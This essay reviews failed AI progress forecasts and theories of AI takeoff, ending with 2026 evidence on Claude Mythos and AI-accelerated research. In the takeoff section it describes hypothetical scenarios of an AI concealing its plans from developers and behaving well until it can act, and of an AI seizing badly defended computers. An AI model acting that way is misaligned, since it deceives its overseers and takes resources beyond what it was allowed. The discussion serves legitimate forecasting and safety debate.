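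These errors affected the third method's advice, which was to use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla. Their main conclusion held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and still supported its guidance. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again and got an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one.

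Researchers took 26 months to find that the 2020 exponent was wrong and almost four and a half years to explain why. The main fault was in the measurements, since the same power law gave the right answer once researchers counted compute properly and trained the small models well. But the correction also brought a real change for anyone forecasting benchmark scores, because developers could now train better models with the same compute. Chinchilla's MMLU score soon proved another forecast wrong.

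### Mathematics scores three years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the record scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were the results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
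| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, the forecasters predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. AI had almost reached the 2025 forecast by 2022.

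The forecasters had used a reasonable curve. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which suits scores that can't pass 100%, their MATH forecasts are fairly close to a straight line, rising by between 0.5 and 0.9 a year. The actual score rose by 2.6 in ten months, almost as much as they had expected in four years.

All of that rise came from one model, Minerva, which Google released on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then the record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have been too optimistic instead of too pessimistic.

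Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. It also worked through each problem step by step and chose the most common answer from many attempts. The results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without these techniques. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported that scores rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. That conclusion was right, and the better methods arrived the following year.

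The forecasts missed on MATH mainly because of a real change in how developers built models for mathematics. On MMLU, Chinchilla had the winning score.

The forecasters' judgment was also partly at fault, because a low score on a test that hardly anyone has tried to solve is weak evidence of how hard the test is. Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be, but that doesn't explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, had no such limit and still gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would pass 50% by 2026.

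The following year's results suggest that better forecasts were possible. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) graded forecasts made in July 2022, including Steinhardt's own. The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. Steinhardt had listed specific improvements that might come, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, though Steinhardt had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla should already give 74.2%.

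Two questions aren't much evidence for Steinhardt's method, and the scoring rules also affected the result. Another version of the system that scored 69.6% did about 10 points better, but it didn't count because its developers had trained it on material the rules didn't allow. A version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% in August 2023, but the rules banned calculators.

### A 2.3% chance of a gold medal

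Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting all kinds of events. They worked partly in teams and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and in September the institute published its review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI:

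| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes in the table weren't independent, because progress in general-purpose language models improved all four scores. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four.

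The participants greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters weren't poor forecasters overall either, since their accuracy on all the resolved questions was almost the same as the experts'.

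The forecasts were wrong partly because they underestimated growth in spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* used answers from the tournament to fill in a model of AI timelines. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' by 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's estimate for the same model was 34% to 91%. Even that was too low for recent years, when Epoch AI now finds that training costs rose 3.5-fold a year. Over three years, that rate multiplies costs by about 43, compared with about 1.4 at the superforecasters' upper figure of 11%.

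Better information was available four months before the tournament began, when Sevilla and colleagues published their trends. Even the slow trend, for large-scale models, implied that compute would grow 2.3-fold a year. If chips gave 49% more performance per dollar each year, as they have since 2023, spending would still have to rise by more than 50% a year to sustain that growth. Discussion didn't always help either. On a question about compute in 2030, the experts started well above the superforecasters, then lowered their forecasts after the two groups talked.

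Some forecasts were also out of date. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

The main fault was therefore judgment. But better spending forecasts might not have predicted the Olympiad result, because it came from reasoning models, which nobody had built in 2022. The institute also hasn't shown that participants with higher spending forecasts did better on the benchmarks.

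The review also compared participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did no better than either formula. The group's median forecast may have slightly beaten the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend. This isn't strong evidence that trend lines work well for AI, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. It does suggest that forecasters should have a specific reason to predict slower growth than the trend.

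### The wall of late 2024

Forecasts that AI was about to hit a wall also predicted too little progress, but this time the forecasters had a specific reason. In November 2024 Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that overall AI progress was about to stall.

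Few of those who predicted "a wall" gave a number or a date, so their forecast is harder to grade than the others. If they meant that frontier capability would rise more slowly than before, the forecast failed badly, because growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had just sped up from 6 points a year to 14.

The reports about pretraining may still have been largely correct, since GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 despite its much larger pretraining run. The mistake was to assume that AI progress depended on pretraining alone. Chips, similarly, kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising.

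The reports of a wall were mainly an error of judgment, because o1-preview was already public when they appeared. But two months of data was too little to show that it had started a faster trend, so a cautious forecaster could reasonably have been unsure. By January 2026, fourteen months after those reports, Epoch AI (2026) could say that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating, helped by reasoning models.

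### Counting the faults

| Failed forecast | Main fault | What else contributed | Time from forecast to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2018 | Curve | A jump in spending | 3 years 9 months |
| Best model size, 2020 | Measure | Poor settings for small models | 4 years 5 months |
| MATH and MMLU, 2021 | Change in the world | Judgment | 10 months |
| Expert tournament, 2022 | Judgment | New kinds of model | About 3 years |
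| The wall, 2024 | Judgment | A new source of progress | About 14 months |

Two of the five failures were mainly errors of judgment, and the other three kinds of fault account for one each. But a real change in how developers spent money or trained models contributed to every failure except the 2020 scaling law, so someone who gave those changes more weight could reasonably call them the main fault in four of the five cases. The count depends too heavily on how the faults are weighted to serve as a base rate. It doesn't show, for instance, that one surprise in five comes from a faulty measure.

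The sample is also biased, because these forecasts are well known for failing in interesting ways and few people investigate why a forecast was right. The forecasts aren't independent either, since the tournament used two of Steinhardt's benchmarks and Chinchilla appears in two of the cases.

The last three forecasts expected too little progress, but broader evidence doesn't suggest that AI forecasters nearly always do. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. The review also cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected *more* progress than occurred.

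The institute's tournament comes closest to a fair sample because its organizers chose the questions before anyone knew which forecasts would fail. Its next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

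## What theories of AI takeoff predict for trend lines

No earlier technology did its own research, so forecasters have no precedent for what would happen if AI models took over the work of improving AI. Each improvement might then speed up the next, and past growth rates would be a poor guide. The dispute over *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, is largely about how strong that feedback would be. Trend data are relevant to the dispute because each theory predicts different trend lines before and during takeoff.

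### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued again in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities.)

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky observed that fairly constant evolutionary pressure had improved hominid brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that brains of constant quality had then built up knowledge at an exponential rate or faster. The source of improvement stayed about the same in both cases, but an AI that rewrites itself also changes the source. Yudkowsky compared this to using a bond's interest to buy more bonds, which produces exponential growth, whereas setting the interest aside adds the same amount every year.

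Yudkowsky argued that the curve should change drastically once AI does the research that improves AI. Either each improvement would lead to too little further improvement and progress would stall, or progress would accelerate rapidly. A smooth takeoff at a speed people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. On this view, a long exponential trend is no reason to expect the same growth to continue. Moore's Law held while people did the research, and it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the faster computers were doing it.

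Progress could also jump because of something outside the self-improvement loop. For example, a slowly improving AI might take over thousands of badly defended computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as good at improving itself, that could be enough to start runaway improvement, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

Yudkowsky declined to predict the curve, saying that real progress would include too many bottlenecks and lucky finds. A commenter replied that someone who can't calculate the curve can't know that the "keyhole", the range of diminishing returns that would produce a soft takeoff, is small. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers who don't know an asteroid's exact path can still estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit Earth. They can do that because they know the law of gravity, but nobody had an equally reliable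 law for AI research.

Hanson also expected a break, like the past jumps in economic growth described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about where it would appear. In the debate collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another so well that it expects to take over most industries, and doubted that any company could do this alone. He expected improvements to spread through trade, so many trends, including output, wages and the results of competing AI developers, should bend at about the same time. Yudkowsky thought one project could leave all the others behind, in which case economic data might show nothing unusual until very late.

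Some people thought it wiser to ignore both theories. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *The Weak Inside View* argued that people who bet on computers improving faster or slower than Moore's Law had done badly, while those who simply looked at the graphs had done well. That is a good record, but all of it comes from a period when humans did the research.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

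In the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff and proposed a measurable test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of 19% a year, about five times the recent rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

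The essay mainly argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already good enough to transform the economy. If so, annual growth can't go from 3% to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

A comment on *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* gives a simple case. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year:

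| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in one year, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. AI output grows at a constant rate throughout, which makes it a straight line on a log scale. The total bends because fast-growing AI output has overtaken slow-growing human output. A forecaster who tracked only the total would probably report a structural break, but could predict the bend years ahead by tracking AI output separately.

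If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when total output was only 150. No four-year doubling would have come before it, so this similarly smooth curve would count as a fast takeoff. Christiano's test therefore measures how steep the transition is, and a takeoff can count as fast without a jump.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky thought world output was the wrong thing to watch because he expected it to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from regulators, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect growth. If that's right, a takeoff won't show up in economic growth beforehand, and a forecaster who waits for output to double in four years will wait too long.

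### Would competing investors smooth out the jumps?

Christiano's argument also depends on investors. If a developer could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world. With many well-funded competitors, somebody will take each profitable step as soon as it becomes possible. Large jumps should then happen only in fields where few people have been trying.

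Computer Go was their main test case. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how far DeepMind's Go programs had run ahead of the old trend. Christiano's first estimate was about five or six years. Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo points, a rating based on who beats whom. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the old rate was about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead

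Christiano settled on an estimate of about ten years for the jump, partly because some of the gain came from using more computing power during play. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years in its survey of technologies, so this one is about large enough to qualify. Christiano attributed the jump to the arrival of a large laboratory in a field where individual programmers had set most of the earlier records.

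Yudkowsky objected to the way people choose such measures. Christiano had first counted progress in "stones", the handicap that makes a game of Go even, and Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had tried different measures in hindsight until the jump looked predictable. He was wrong in this case, since each stone equalled a fixed number of Elo points and the chart dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But his objection holds in general, because almost any history contains some quantity that rose smoothly, and forecasters can use it only if they pick it beforehand.

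A smooth measure may also leave out what people most want to know. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the qualitative change that many users felt. Christiano replied that GPT-3 had cost about 100 times as much, so a large improvement was unsurprising. The higher cost explains the size of the gain but not which abilities came with it. Similarly, an accurate forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict when the model will learn arithmetic.

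Yudkowsky's most worrying example is an AI that is getting better at hiding its plans from its developers. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything and act. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even though its skill at concealment may have risen smoothly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not settle their disagreement with historical examples. Yudkowsky relied heavily on human evolution, in which a fairly small change to an ape's brain eventually led to nuclear reactors and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful models and will find most of the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows that a small change in design can bring a huge range of abilities. He also doubted that investors know which projects to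 fund. He argued that the Wright brothers' aeroplane received a tiny share of the money spent on transport, and that the decisive AI could likewise be an odd prototype outside the mainstream of a crowded field.

Christiano named a condition that would weaken this view. If developers had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in one year, it would no longer be true that competitors had already taken the easy steps. A forecaster can check this condition because spending is much easier to track than the readiness of a secret prototype.

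### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would resolve soon, and found one in competition mathematics. They each estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano put it at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth.

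Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted rules, which *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces. The AI had to exist before 15 July and could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and got no partial credit. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred systems and report only the best.

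OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results that July. Each solved all of the six problems except the last, so the event given a 4% chance didn't happen. Christiano conceded the main bet.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky earned log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit when it happened. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted them equally and had no other evidence would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano.

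But the bet tested their views on mathematics more than their theories of takeoff. Christiano wrote beforehand that it would reveal little about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also wrote that it would reveal little about crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proof. His first guess was far below 8%, and he raised it after looking at some problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also gave a figure close to 8%, so the mistake was not limited to people who believe in a gradual takeoff.

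Christiano had still said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling. Someone who thinks effort and scale both depend on investment has less reason to change their mind.

### An equation for the feedback loop

Yudkowsky's keyhole argument has since become easier to check, because researchers have written the loop as an equation. A common version comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth:

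dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · L^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. When people do the research, this rate stays constant only if growth in the number of researchers exactly offsets ideas getting harder to find. A straight line on a log chart can therefore depend on a workforce that keeps growing.

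*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains what changes when AI supplies the labour. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the compute they run on. The growth rate becomes

δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With compute held constant, everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency is doubling every eight months when AI takes over the research. Here is how four values of λ compare with a forecaster's exponential trend line that keeps the eight-month doubling time:

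| λ | Shape of the curve | Gap from the trend line after a year | Time until the gap is a factor of two | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Slows down | 9% below | 36 months | 13 months |
| 0.5 | Exponential | None | Never | 8 months |
| 0.7 | Infinite at 58 months | 13% above | 25 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.0 | Infinite at 23 months | 53% above | 14 months | 3 months |

(These values of λ and β are illustrations, not estimates.)

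A year after AI takes over, the curves for 0.3 and 0.7 are still within 13% of the trend line, a gap too small to detect when a single measurement can be off by a factor of two. Yet growth is already slowing on one curve, while the other will reach infinity in less than four years. In the fastest case, a forecaster who waits for a factor-of-two gap has only nine months left before the curve reaches infinity. An exponential trend in the first year is therefore almost no evidence against a runaway loop.

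The equation also shows that the keyhole is wider than Yudkowsky thought. With constant compute, steady growth does require λ to equal β exactly. But if compute keeps growing at a constant rate, any λ below β eventually produces steady exponential growth, with

growth rate of A = λ/(β − λ) × growth rate of C

When λ is 0.3 and β is 0.5, efficiency grows 1.5 times as fast as compute on a log scale. If the compute for AI researchers doubles every year, efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, and the slowdown in the first row of the table never happens. Progress dwindles only if compute also stops growing.

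The equation behind the runaway cases assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but developers have to train and test a new model first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. It does in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, where computers do the research and every doubling of their speed halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

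If no generation can take less than three months, the doubling times stop shrinking after the fourth doubling, and speed then doubles every three months. On a log chart, the trend curves upward for a few years and then becomes a steeper straight line. Even with a fixed generation time, growth can stay faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last, but it never reaches infinity. Both the time between model generations and the gain from each one are therefore worth tracking.

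The shape of the curve also depends on the scale chosen for A. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Why faster researchers may have to wait for chips

The main objection to a runaway loop is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Suppose a project spends half its time running experiments and half on thinking and writing code. If AI does the second half ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). Even if thinking and coding took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast. If experiments take a fifth of the time, the maximum speedup is fivefold.

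In the feedback equation, this bottleneck lowers λ as AI labour outgrows compute. If λ starts above β, progress could speed up for a while, until λ falls below β. The early data would look like the start of a runaway, but the trend would later settle back to a pace set by the supply of chips.

After METR published its findings on AI research at Anthropic, Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) considered how recent evidence bears on this objection. Davidson splits the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress can accelerate at constant compute only if the combined effect of these links is strong enough.

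Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in Epoch AI's capability index brought a large rise in useful research labour. This could matter a great deal, because the equation assumes that labour rises only in proportion to A. If labour rises as A^1.5 instead, the growth rate depends on A^(1.5λ−β). With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, the exponent changes from −0.1 to +0.1, so the growth rate rises with A instead of falling.

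The compute bottleneck belongs to the second stage. On Davidson's account, extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, although growth in compute hasn't sped up. That counts against the strongest version of the objection, that extra labour makes little difference unless compute growth speeds up too. In the simple example above, it rules out experiments taking half the time or more. But progress could still hit a limit at three or five times the old speed, and Davidson considers these later bottlenecks the most plausible kind. Algorithms that improve efficiency only at larger scale could also hold back the loop. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past efficiency gains to such algorithms.

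The evidence on the last stage is weaker. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which allowed more progress for the same effort. Davidson concludes that research effort yields a little more progress than expected.

A forecaster risks counting the same acceleration twice. If AI labour caused it, it is good evidence that labour can speed up research without more compute. If reinforcement learning caused it, it provides little evidence about bottlenecks and should raise only the estimate of how well effort pays off. Davidson accepts this trade-off between the first and third stages, but it affects the second just as much. The bottleneck view has failed its first test only to the extent that AI labour caused the doubling.

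Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but could still go either way. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. A trend line that becomes two or three times as steep therefore doesn't show a runaway loop. To show one, the line has to keep getting steeper while compute grows at its old rate.

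### What would count against each theory

| Observation | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed of AI research, and rival developers stay close together | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| World output doubles in four years, before AI is far beyond people | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| A cheap project leaves well-funded rivals far behind within weeks | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |
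| AI does nearly all AI research for years, but progress never exceeds three times its old speed | Counts against | Little bearing | Counts against |
| World output stays on trend until AI is far beyond people | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |

The first row is the closest to events so far, but it doesn't help distinguish between the theories. In 2021 Christiano predicted that people and AI together would at some point be twice as good at improving AI, and that the next doublings might take six months and then three. Yudkowsky accepted that useful AI tools could appear before the end, and wouldn't have been surprised if coding models had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Because his view allows for both outcomes, neither would give it much support.

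The fourth row fits neither theory. Christiano's gradual takeoff still accelerates, so a lasting compute bottleneck would refute it as well as Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff. Christiano's theory therefore doesn't support a forecast of steady progress based on scarce chips.

The economic tests are hard to bet on because everyone might be dead by the time Yudkowsky could win. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested a way around this. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045, clearly caused by automation. Yudkowsky would win early if, for example, growth reached 50% in one year after being below 10% the year before. Yudkowsky had also said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

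A quicker test is to compare how long successive doublings in the speed of AI research take. If compute grows at its old rate and the second doubling takes much less time than the first, the feedback is getting stronger. If it takes much longer, either the easy ideas are running out or the researchers are waiting for chips. Giving some of them more compute would show which.

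## Whether 2026 shows one jump or a steeper line

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. It scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's internal capability index. Seven months later, after an investigation inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Forecasters first proposed that the measure was faulty, then that their forecasting models were missing a variable, and then that the break was real. They could test these explanations against newer models as they were released.

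### One new point, two slopes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the index, called AECI, as the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks to put about 300 models on one scale. Few benchmarks and models link the private results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic kept only the Claude models that set records and fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it. It tried each of the three models before Mythos as the breakpoint. These were the lowest and highest results, in points a year:

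| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both fits use the same scores, and almost all of the bend comes from Mythos. It was about 6 points above an old line that rose about 15 points a year. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.6, Anthropic gained those extra points in two months. If it began with Opus 4.5, the company took more than four. For a new line that starts on the old one and passes through Mythos,

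ratio = 1 + (height above the old line) / (old slope × years since the breakpoint)

This gives ratios of 3.4 for the later breakpoint and 2.1 for the earlier one. Anthropic's ratios differ because it fitted its lines to all the scores and didn't force them through Mythos. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the 3.4 would have been 2.3. The highest ratio therefore depends as much on the gap between two announcements as on the pace of research.

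Mythos's score was also very uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, a 6-point gain in capability should raise its score from 50% to 65%. If the model is already 20 points above that difficulty, the same gain raises its score only from 88% to 93%. If 5% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, they could hide that whole increase.

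Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This probably understates the error, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the method would give only about half the true sampling error. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and found that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

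### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit roughly two years of progress into one. Acceleration from hiring or extra compute doesn't count. The company concluded that Mythos hadn't crossed the threshold, but it was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this. Interviews are also better for tracing a single discovery than for adding up thousands of small time savings.

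Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos can't reflect Mythos's effect on research, because the company built Mythos with the help of earlier models. Any such effect should appear in its successors.

Anthropic staff said in a survey that Mythos made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers still have to test promising ideas in large experiments. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Anthropic also looked into early reports that Mythos had made major discoveries and found that they were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

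### Opus 4.7 and Benjamin Todd's tests

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 1.0 point above the old line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. At the old rate of progress, Mythos was about five months ahead of the old line and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

The most likely difference was size. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the Opus models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz had already argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a trend break after accounting for its size and the time since the last model, although being able to increase size again was effectively a trend break in itself. When Opus 4.7 fell on the line, he took the result as further support for this argument in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

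Opus 4.7 is therefore evidence against the idea that Anthropic had found a method that immediately improved all its models. We can't tell from it whether Mythos was speeding up research, because nine days is far too short for any effect to appear.

That spring Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, set out four explanations for Mythos's position. They imply different things about the models that come next:

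| Explanation | What later models should do |
|---|---|
| Mythos's score was a fluke | Return to the old line |
| Anthropic did an unusually large training run | Stay above the old line for a while, but rise no faster |
| Models are learning general skills for long tasks | Keep pulling away on long tasks, but less on other tests |
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Keep pulling away on most tests, even without larger models |

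Todd found a fluke or a large training run most plausible. A commenter objected to the explanation that models were learning general skills, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish projects lasting several weeks isn't automatically good at planning ones that last years. Todd rejected faster research as an explanation after a short calculation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had estimated that AI made researchers' labour about 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. Because progress also depends on compute, that would speed it up only about 1.2 times, whereas explaining Mythos seemed to require a threefold speed-up.

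Todd also listed what to watch over the following three months, including whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success and whether the next one or two major models would also be above trend on the capability index. He also listed whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing at its faster rate, whether better estimates of how much AI helps researchers would appear, and whether the price of renting chips would keep rising.

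The next models' scores were the best of these tests. Revenue and chip prices reflect demand, which could rise under any of the four explanations, even if Mythos's index score was partly luck. The horizon test could show that Mythos was ahead of the trend on long tasks, but not whether its successors would get further ahead of it.

The result of the index test, though, depended on whose models made up the trend. By one estimate Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index, but it was well ahead on Anthropic's. A commenter pointed out that the two figures used the same data, since someone had converted AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale. Mythos could be far above Anthropic's old trend and still close to the whole field's, because Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch AI's own index, Claude Fable 5 later kept the frontier rising at 15 points a year through June, the same rate as before.

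### The jump in hacking

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June on hacking, the skill that had alarmed people most. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

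Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, partly because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos and partly because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap clearly.

The evidence on *finding* weaknesses was much less clear, though its chart looked more dramatic. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme had offered up to $100 million of free use to people searching for them, so the count could have risen sharply without any change in what models could find. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

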